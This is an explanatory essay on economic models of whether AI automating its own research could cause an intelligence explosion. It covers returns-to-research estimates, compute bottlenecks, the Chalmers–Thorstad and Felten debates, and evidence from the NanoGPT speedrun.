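The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data. In the notation used here, it reads:

rate of improvement = constant × E^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is the level of technology. For AI software it usually stands for algorithmic efficiency.
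- E is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work.
- λ (lambda) is the elasticity that links effort to progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.7, duplicated work leaves them only 62 percent faster.
- β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the technology improves.

The letters have nothing to do with those in the scaling law or in METR's formula. The exponent 1 − β is easier to understand after dividing both sides by A, which turns the rate of improvement into a percentage growth rate:

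growth rate = constant × E^λ / A^β

If β is 0, a team of constant size can produce the same percentage growth forever. If β is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the percentage growth the team can produce. A team that first improved the technology by 10 percent a year would improve it by 5 percent a year once it was twice as good.

### When automated research speeds up

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Chan and colleagues substitute this into the equation:

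growth rate = constant × A^λ / A^β = constant × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the output of the research workforce by 2^λ and the difficulty of further progress by 2^β. Software-only growth therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β. Economists usually express this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. In the long run, r is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative effort doubles. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady percentage rate, and if r is below 1, growth gradually slows.

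For example, let β be 1, so that r equals λ, and let the first doubling take 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before:

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 14.8 months | 12 months | 9.7 months |
| Third doubling | 18.2 months | 12 months | 7.9 months |
| First ten doublings together | 30 years | 10 years | 4.7 years |
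| All doublings together | no limit | no limit | 64 months |

The last row shows where the idea of a runaway comes from. When r is 1.3, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 64 months. The doublings also continue forever when r is 0.7, but each one takes longer than the one before.

The threshold matters much less over the first few years. The first three doublings take 45 months at r = 0.7 and 30 months at r = 1.3, and technology becomes eight times better in both cases. Someone living through this early period might have trouble telling the two cases apart. Even with r below 1, AI could still speed up its own development, because automation could bring a large one-time increase in research effort, but that increase would not sustain itself.

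The derivation depends on E rising in proportion to A, which is exactly right only if A measures how efficiently a model of fixed ability runs. In practice, much of the gain goes into training more capable models. Chan and colleagues therefore have to assume that a model trained with twice the effective compute is worth twice as many researchers, which they call questionable. The assumption may understate the gain, because a huge number of mediocre researchers may never match one excellent one. It may also overstate the gain, because a model with twice the effective compute might be only slightly better at research. Ord points out that the usual version of the model describes an explosion of labour, in which AI workers become more numerous but no more capable. Even unlimited copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page, would make few discoveries.

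### Why growth would stop short of infinity

In the example with r at 1.3, the 85th doubling would take less than a second. No research process could move that fast, because somebody has to test each new algorithm before the next improvement can build on it. Ord shows that if each trip around the loop takes any minimum amount of time, growth to infinity is impossible, however large the gain from each trip.

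He illustrates this with a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI researchers run on computers whose speed they double in two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If we add a rule that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory has to make the new chips, the acceleration stops after the fifth doubling. Speed then doubles every month, which is ordinary exponential growth of about four-thousandfold a year. A minimum doubling time can thus keep speed from becoming infinite while still allowing very fast growth.

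Growth must also level off at some point. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because software can't become more efficient without limit, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. Ord lists several limits that AI might reach well before any limit on intelligence itself, such as the best performance possible with neural networks or with the available training data. He thinks growth could speed up as AI takes over research, continue for a while at a fast but steady rate, and then flatten.

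Part of the talk of infinity comes from the choice of scale. Engineers measure reliability by the average time between failures, which becomes infinite when a machine stops failing. Measured by success rate, the same machine may only have gone from 99.9 percent to 100 percent. METR's time horizon works somewhat like the average time between failures, so an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like METR's. Such an AI could still be worse than people at other things.

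### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known evidence of diminishing returns concerns Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then.

The 2017 version of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of chip researchers by dividing the research spending of about 40 chip companies and equipment makers by the wages of highly educated workers. Research productivity, defined as the percentage growth achieved per researcher, fell by 6.8 percent a year in chip research between 1971 and 2014, or by half every ten years. It fell by about 5 percent a year in research on crop yields, and at similar rates in research on cancer and heart disease.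 It also fell at more than 85 percent of the companies examined. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has, if anything, slowed.

Declining research productivity shows only that β is above zero, although people often cite these results as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Whether growth would accelerate depends on r. When effort and technology both grow steadily, r is roughly the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of effort. Over those 43 years, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was about 5. Moore's law is a striking example of ideas getting harder to find, yet by this measure fully automated chip research would accelerate rapidly. Actual chip research didn't accelerate this way because it was done by people, and making chips denser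 did not produce more people.

The figure of 5 is rough. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on how broadly they defined chip research, which would put r between about 4.6 and 7. Their spending figures also include equipment, so the returns to labour alone would be lower. For the whole American economy, their central estimate implies an r of only 0.32. The estimates of 5 and 0.32 differ partly because they measure different things. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not double the economy's productivity, and similarly, a model trained twice as efficiently may not be twice as useful.

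Erdil and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the figure for the whole economy. The number of researchers and the economy's productivity rose so steadily and so closely together that 66 years of data provide about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent observations would. The data could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. That is hard to believe, but the data alone barely support the claim that research drives growth, so the estimate depends on assuming it.

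### Estimates for AI software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four kinds of software, two of them within AI. They measured research effort by counting how many people published papers in each field, and they measured progress using published estimates of how fast efficiency had improved. In computer vision, for instance, efficiency doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022, while the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of authors gives an r of 1.45.

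Because this amounts to a single observation per field, they used Bayesian statistics, which combine data with a statement of what one believed beforehand. They began with very vague beliefs, under which r was equally likely to be above or below 1 and could easily be 0.03 or 37. The data narrowed this range considerably:

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
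| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, used in planning and scheduling | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the same method to vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of papers. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90 percent range of 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields begin at 0.73 and 0.38, well below the threshold.

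Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate at such values if no bottleneck appeared. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling of training efficiency every four and a half months, they find that progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, when a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

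This forecast depends on more than r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work alone would make the gain less than twofold. Bloom and colleagues note that economists have not agreed on a value for λ, and that one economist has considered values above 1 because a larger network of researchers might be more productive. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, and hope the ratio of the two exponents is more reliable than either one. But the speed of an acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. If both exponents were half as large, r would stay the same, but the time needed to become ten times faster would rise from 17 months to 32, so the evidence for an acceleration is better than the evidence for any particular schedule.

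Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure effort more directly by combining OpenAI's staff with its computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of the company's research spending, so total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. They assumed that efficiency tripled each year, which makes the ratio of its growth rate to that of effort about 0.96.

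Existing data are too imprecise to show whether AI progress would sustain its own acceleration or gradually slow down. Estimates of yearly progress in efficiency range from less than twofold to more than tenfold. The same formula gives an r of 0.6 if efficiency doubles each year and 2 if it rises tenfold. The simple ratio can also mislead when growth has not been steady. For the chess program Stockfish, which has much better records than AI research as a whole, it gives an r of 2.4, while a more careful statistical method gives about 0.8.

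Some of the likely errors would mean that the true r is higher than estimated. Language model research borrows heavily from other fields. For example, one of the techniques that make very large networks trainable came from computer vision, and academic researchers still contribute ideas that companies use. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort inside companies, so including it would lower the growth in effort needed to explain the same progress. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after pretraining.

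Other errors would make it lower. Training compute was growing very quickly during the years in question, and some algorithms save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Researchers may therefore have credited software with gains that would not have happened on a fixed stock of chips. Experiments also need compute. Under a simple assumption about how far labour can replace compute, Ho and Whitfill divide every estimate by three, which puts them all below 1.

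The equation itself may also fail in an intelligence explosion. Economists developed it for research workforces and economies that grow by a few percent a year, not for research effort that grows by orders of magnitude within a few years. Ho and Whitfill note that the equation allows progress to become almost instantaneous if enough researchers work at once, even though some innovations have to come before others. They recommend experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Until someone runs them, r for AI software could be above or below 1. Central estimates above 1 are a good reason to take acceleration seriously, but they are too weak to make it the expected outcome.

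### Chalmers's proportionality thesis and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Chalmers reached the same issue without the equation. In 2010, he set out Good's argument step by step and identified the premise it most depends on, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10 percent more intelligent can design a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent again, the sequence can continue until machines are far beyond human level.

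Chalmers considered the objection that a 10 percent gain in intelligence might yield only a 5 percent gain in the next machine. He thought the opposite more likely, because small differences in ability between people already seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, while most people never design anything of comparable importance.

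The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that such defences rest on growth assumptions with too little support. He is objecting to the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, which he considers extraordinary enough to need very strong evidence. His main reasons for doubting it are these:

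- Good ideas get harder to find, as the research on chips shows.
- One slow step can hold back a process even if every other step improves.
- Chips and energy have physical limits, so growth that depends on them can't continue indefinitely.
- In many fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady, roughly linear gains in performance.

In terms of the research equation, the proportionality thesis can mean two different things. The first is that research effort rises in proportion to intelligence. The derivation of r assumes this, and it leaves the outcome open because β may still exceed λ. The second is that each machine's successor is better by the same proportion, which does not determine how long the successor takes to build. In the example with r at 0.7, technology keeps improving in steps of 10 percent forever, but the first step takes six weeks and the hundredth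 takes more than two years. Chalmers could therefore be right that the sequence leads far beyond human intelligence, and growth could still be far too slow to count as an explosion.

His example of Turing compares contemporaries who faced the same problems, so it suggests that ability matters a great deal when the difficulty is fixed. It does not settle the matter either, because β describes how the difficulty changes after researchers like Turing have made the easier discoveries.

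Thorstad's objections have mixed success against the same equation. Defenders of an explosion already accept that ideas get harder to find, since every estimate of r includes a positive β, and they can reply that r for chips was still about 5. Physical limits determine how far growth can go, and would prevent a take-off only if they were close. A thousandfold improvement that then stopped would still satisfy most definitions of an intelligence explosion. The objection about slow steps is more damaging, because the basic equation includes only one kind of effort and cannot represent an input that stays fixed. On the burden of proof, defenders now have measurements of r with central values above 1, which Chalmers did not have. Those measurements make an acceleration plausible, but they are far from showing that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

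### Felten's chess argument

The computer scientist Ed Felten made the case for linear gains in January 2018, on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. He plotted the Elo ratings of the best chess programs from the 1980s onward. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 percent against them. The programs' ratings had risen in nearly a straight line, by about 50 points a year, even though computing power and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially.

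Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. Suppose an AI's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence:

rate of improvement = constant × log(intelligence)

Making the AI a million times as intelligent would then speed up its progress only twice as much as making it a thousand times as intelligent. Over a time T, intelligence would grow roughly as T × log(T), which is barely faster than linear growth. Felten, who had studied computational complexity, found such diminishing returns very plausible for machine design. He argued that anyone who predicts an explosion has to explain why they don't apply, though he did not claim to know that they do.

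Felten's readers objected to his use of the Elo scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Each additional 120 points doubles those odds, so the chess programs' odds against a fixed opponent had been doubling about every two and a half years. In his reply, *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that the two scales gave the same predictions, but considered Elo more natural because chess officials had chosen it long before the debate about AI. The American chess federation, for example, divides players into classes 200 points wide.

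He added that the straight line would soon end in any case. If a program makes a mistake on one move in a hundred and games last 50 moves, then by his simplified calculation it would play half its games perfectly. It would draw those games even against a perfect opponent, scoring at least 25 percent, so its rating could be no more than 200 points below the highest possible. The best programs were then rated 3400 to 3500. He cited an estimate that perfect play would rate about 3600, and he expected ratings to level off within a few years.

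Tradition is a weak reason for preferring Elo here. Chess officials chose it because it makes pairings and rankings convenient, not to measure how much research a machine can do. In *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten himself called putting numbers on intelligence "fraught with complexity". The measure of technology in the research equation has to be one that feeds back into research effort. For software on a fixed stock of chips, efficiency is a much better candidate than an Elo rating.

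Chess has good data on efficiency too. Erdil and colleagues treat a gain of 100 Elo points by the chess program Stockfish as equivalent to halving the computing power needed for a given standard of play. Steady Elo gains therefore mean exponential growth in efficiency, and Stockfish's efficiency grew by about 55 percent a year between 2013 and 2024. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network, so progress had not simply faded away by then. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by counting the tests that the project ran on proposed changes to the program. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which makes r about 0.8, with a margin of error too wide to exclude 1.

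This supports Felten's conclusion that improvement in chess would not explode, but it contradicts his view that growth would be barely faster than linear. With those exponents, each doubling would take only 6 percent longer than the one before. If the first took 12 months, a thousandfold improvement would take about 13 years, compared with ten years if every doubling took 12 months. In the research equation, Felten's logarithmic rule requires r to be about one half or less. The central estimates for AI software are well above that, although dividing them by three to allow for fixed compute would bring several close to one half.

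## What faster thinking and more copies add when compute is fixed

The research equation treats effort as a single quantity, which AI could supply in enormous amounts once it can do all the research. Chan and colleagues estimate how much one company could supply with the chips it already has. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as a researcher's working day. The size of the workforce is then:

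10¹³ tokens a day / (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That is 20 million, with a range of 2 million to 200 million because a day's work might take ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many. Today's leading AI companies employ thousands of people.

The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more compute than current models. If it needed 100 times as much for a day's work, the same chips could run only 200,000 researchers. The company would also have to stop serving customers, since the calculation uses all its inference compute. But even 200,000 is far more researchers than any AI company employs, and the number would grow as models became cheaper to run. The price of reaching a given level of ability has been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, the workforce would grow 100-fold in between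 eight months and two years, while America's research workforce took seven decades to grow that much. Part of the fall in price came from better chips, however, so growth on the same chips would be slower.

Faster thinking and more copies are two ways to use the same chips. Twenty million AI researchers working at human speed write as many tokens as 400,000 working at 50 times human speed. In practice the faster team would probably cost more, because chips are most economical when they handle many requests together. AI research also needs experiments. Testing an idea for a better algorithm usually requires training a model with it, and OpenAI already uses most of its research compute for experiments and other development work. On a fixed stock of chips, every additional AI researcher leaves less compute for testing ideas.

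### Substitutes and complements

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month, then gains 9,900 AI researchers but no chips. If labour and compute are complements, so that each discovery takes one month of a researcher's time and one experiment, the laboratory still makes 100 discoveries a month. If they are substitutes, so that a month of careful thought can fully replace an experiment, two months of researcher time are also enough for a discovery, and the laboratory goes from 100 discoveries a month to 5,050.

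Most real inputs lie somewhere between these extremes. Economists describe where with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily one input can replace another. The usual equation is:

research effort = (γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

- K is the compute available for research.
- L is labour, whether human or AI.
- γ (gamma) is the weight of compute.

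When σ is exactly 1, the equation becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). If compute and labour have equal weight and compute stays fixed, extra labour multiplies research effort by these amounts:

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

When σ is below 1, adding labour raises research effort only up to a limit, so a laboratory with 10,000 times the labour does hardly better than one with 100 times.

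This makes the condition for software-only acceleration depend on σ. If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If σ is 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 3 when compute has two-thirds of the weight. This is the same as dividing the estimates of r by three, as Ho and Whitfill did. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology improves. But if β were negative, even a fixed team of humans could cause an explosion, which is hard to reconcile with the history of research.

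### What company budgets reveal

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the decisions of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Across 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they compared research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 2 percent more of it per employee, σ is 2.

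Their first model uses raw compute and gives a σ of 2.58. On that estimate, labour and compute are good substitutes, so millions of AI researchers could achieve a great deal with a fixed stock of chips.

The second model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. It replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

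number of experiments = x × research compute / training compute

Here x is the benefit of learning from smaller runs. If researchers can draw reliable conclusions from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. If σ is zero, more researchers would add nothing without more experiments. Better algorithms would not help either, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for the main training run by the same factor, so the ratio between the two does not change.

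Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if they were using it in place of people. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments.

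The data are too weak to decide between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that fraction would matter little if the true fraction stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable because the assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant throughout. The staff counts also include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from sources such as job advertisements.

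Whitfill and Wu report that other versions of the analysis gave qualitatively similar results, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first model's σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is slightly below the threshold of 1, although the margin of error includes 1. The evidence that labour can replace compute is therefore less robust than it appears from the headline figure, even if raw compute is the right thing to count.

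### Getting more from each experiment

A fixed x, however large, does not remove the bottleneck in the second model. It allows more experiments at the start, but the number of experiments then stays the same while the workforce grows. To avoid the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller runs. Chan and colleagues think this is plausible, because scaling laws already let developers predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones. They also suggest reducing the compute each experiment uses, shifting to kinds of research that need less of it, and looking for improvements that need no experiments. For example, a programmer who removes unnecessary steps from training code may be able to confirm the gain without training a large model.

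How much thinking can replace testing also depends on what there is to discover. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) compares innovation to searching a landscape for its highest point. If every point's height is random, intelligence doesn't help, just as it doesn't help someone guess a randomly chosen safe combination. If the landscape has a hidden structure, a good researcher can infer from a few tests where to look next. AI research clearly has some structure, or scaling laws would not exist. But researchers still can't reliably predict which new designs will work, so thinking is far from being able to replace most experiments.

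### Algorithms that need large training runs

Experiments will probably continue to need a lot of compute, partly because the most important algorithmic advance in language models works much better at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

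Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. The team then added other researchers' estimates for three things it had not tested:

- better training data (about threefold);
- better ways of dividing text into tokens (about 1.6-fold);
- mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token (about twofold).

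The total came to about 76-fold, hundreds of times less than the estimate they were trying to explain.

Most of the missing gain probably came from the switch to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, the previous leading design, at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. They estimate an advantage of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 training runs and 352-fold at the scale of 2023 runs. Correcting the balance between model size and training text, as Hoffmann's team recommended, added another 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 scale and less in smaller runs. Improvements that work about equally well at any size added a further 2.6-fold, and multiplying the three gains at the 2023 scale gives a total of roughly 3,400-fold. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of that total, measured in logarithms.

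The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and Chinchilla had 70 billion. When the team made the difference between the two designs' scaling curves 25 percent larger or smaller, the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But the study ends in 2023, so it provides little evidence about reasoning models.

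The efficiency gain from an algorithm can depend on how much compute is used, which makes it hard to say how fast algorithms have been improving. If developers trained the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with ever more compute, its efficiency advantage over LSTMs would grow by about 63 percent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer would stay at twofold. Nobody in this example discovers anything after the first year, so the apparent progress comes entirely from larger training runs and would stop if compute stopped growing.

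Cunningham and colleagues take this idea to its limit. Researchers usually assume that capability (C) depends on algorithmic efficiency (A) multiplied by training compute (T):

C = A × T

In the limiting case, an algorithm helps only as far as there is enough compute to exploit it:

C = min(A, T) × T

The difference is largest when algorithms improve and compute does not:

| Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | Capability, usual assumption | Capability, limiting case |
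|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 400 |

In the second row, automated researchers have made the algorithms 100 times better. Under the usual assumption, capability rises 100-fold, but in the limiting case it doesn't rise until the developer gets more chips. When compute then doubles, capability quadruples, because the developer can use more of the researchers' improvements.

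Cunningham and colleagues also reply that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that would help only on a fixed budget. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have strong reason to look for such methods, and might find many.

Academic researchers provide a partial test because they have always had small budgets. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the whole field's work between 2012 and 2023 made small training runs about 76 times more efficient, or roughly 1.5-fold a year. That is much slower than the threefold a year that Ho and Whitfill assumed when they calculated a ratio of 0.96 for OpenAI. At 1.5-fold a year, the ratio would be only about 0.35. This comparison is too harsh, since OpenAI's staff were not trying to improve small runs, and a company with a fixed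 number of chips would still have an enormous number of them. But it does suggest that easily found ways to save compute on a fixed budget are not plentiful.

### Research tasks that stay human

So far, the AI researchers in this calculation have been able to do everything a human researcher can. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops that assumption. He objects that in the standard model, a sufficiently large crowd of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own model, AI research consists of many different tasks, and AI progress improves two things:

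- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do.
- Efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

The stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Every task matters to the result, so a lot of progress on one task does little to make up for slow progress on another.

Suppose AI can do half the tasks, and efficiency is so high that it does them instantly. The human researchers can then concentrate on the other half. If no task can make up for another at all, research goes twice as fast. Tadepalli's central assumption is that tasks can make up for one another to some extent, with a σ of 0.61, which raises the limit considerably:

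| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum research speed, σ = 0 | Maximum research speed, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

These limits assume unlimited AI labour, which a fixed stock of chips cannot supply. If a company has 2,000 human researchers and its chips can run enough AI to do the work of 20 million, research can go at most about 10,000 times as fast, however many tasks AI can do. When AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the remaining human work is the tighter limit, at 370 times, but at 99 percent the number of AI researchers becomes the tighter limit.

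In the long run, progress therefore keeps pace with whichever improves more slowly, efficiency or capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster but then has to wait for people. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks without being able to do more work in total.

Tadepalli calculates a return to research, comparable to r, for each, and an explosion needs both returns to exceed 1. For efficiency, he divides the logarithm of its yearly growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of the yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold), which gives 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. At that return, doubling all the research ever done would make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely enough to keep growth going.

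He measures capability by METR's time horizons, which had been doubling every 131 days. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

Both figures are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs, and the 95 percent interval was 0.60 to 8.22 for the return to capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for the return to efficiency. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the simulations, and those simulations ended in an explosion. He warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, much of it noisy and from before AI did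 much research. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

The capability estimate seems the weaker of the two, despite its comfortable margin. It assumes that the difficulty of a research task depends on its length, so that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do everything that takes a person less than eight hours. But an experienced researcher may need only ten minutes to see that a result is an artefact, and AI has had trouble with this kind of judgement. METR's tasks are also mostly checkable, and judging by companies' records, AI does much worse on their employees' real work. If the tasks left to humans are short and hard to check, longer time horizons will not let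 AI take them over as fast as Tadepalli calculates.

His efficiency figure leaves little room for error either. It counts only staff as research input. Ho and Whitfill also counted compute for experiments, and found that OpenAI's total effort grew 3.2-fold a year. Using their measure, the return falls from 1.07 to about 0.8. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out compute for experiments and training, both of which could slow progress further. The model also leaves out two possibilities that would favour faster growth. AI might become much better than any person at choosing research directions, which the model counts only as a gain in efficiency on that task. AI might also take over every task, which can never quite happen in the model.

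Getting around a human bottleneck may not require full automation if the share of work done by humans shrinks fast enough. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson and others in which rapid automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion even while some tasks remain hard to automate. The model includes hardware improvements, so it offers less support for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

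### Duplicated work and long training runs

In a workforce of 20 million, several teams might also pursue the same idea without knowing it, or have to wait for another team's result. The λ in the research equation accounts for this. If the workforce grows 10,000-fold, from 2,000 to 20 million, progress becomes about 630 times as fast with a λ of 0.7, but only 36 times as fast with a λ of 0.39, the estimate for the chess program Stockfish. Nobody has observed a research workforce grow by anything close to this factor, so either figure could be far off.

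Faster thinking is more valuable than extra copies here. If the company runs 400,000 researchers at 50 times human speed instead of 20 million at normal speed, speed brings no duplication, and λ is 0.7, the smaller team makes progress about 2,000 times as fast as the original 2,000 people. The larger team would be about 630 times as fast. AIs could also avoid some duplication by sharing their notes and results immediately, which people in different laboratories rarely do.

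Thinking faster does not make an experiment finish sooner. An AI running at 50 times human speed could do more than twelve years' worth of human thinking during a three-month training run. If each new generation of AI needs such a run, there can be at most four generations a year. As in Ord's argument about minimum times, this limit rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but growth could still be very fast.

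A company can shorten its training runs, but on the same chips a one-month run uses only a third as much compute as a three-month run. At 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, that lowers the model's score by about seven points, or half a year of progress at the recent pace. Algorithms that are three times as efficient would make up for the loss, but the company would then have no efficiency gain left to make the new model better. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could instead keep improving one model through further training. Reasoning models show how much this can achieve, but it is unknown how long developers can go on improving the same model before they need a new one.

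### When the easy gains run out

AI systems already improve AI software without human help, but the gains so far suggest another limit. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples from a tree. AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are like cheap robots that quickly pick every apple up to a certain height. People are slower but can reach the whole tree. In slightly simplified notation:

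apples left = h × e^(−(P + R)) + (1 − h) × e^(−P)

- h is the share of apples within the robot's reach.
- P is the effort of people, adjusted for how quickly they find apples.
- R is the effort of robots, adjusted in the same way.

Suppose robots can reach 60 percent of the apples and work alone. One unit of effort leaves 62 percent of the apples on the tree, three units leave 43 percent, and six units leave just over 40 percent. More robot effort can never bring this below 40 percent, whereas three units of human effort would leave only 5 percent. The second robot is therefore worth much less than the first. A million copies of an AI would likewise quickly finish all the work within their reach and then make no further progress.

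Cunningham and Shetty's best evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. METR (2026) describes it as a small-scale version of pretraining with a public history of contributions. Contestants reduced the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21 percent, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. By April 2026, AI agents had contributed to four recent records. Their gains included about 1.2 percent from replacing slow loops with faster library code and about 0.9 percent from combining two operations on the chip.

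In a similar project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work on his own training code for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training roughly 11 percent faster. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but he considered none of them groundbreaking.

METR (2026) compared people and agents on the speedrun by cost, and estimated that each 1 percent improvement took very roughly $2,500 of human labour. According to Cunningham and colleagues, agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' cost curve came from a single run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study tested agents working alone, whereas researchers normally use AI as a tool and decide where it would help.

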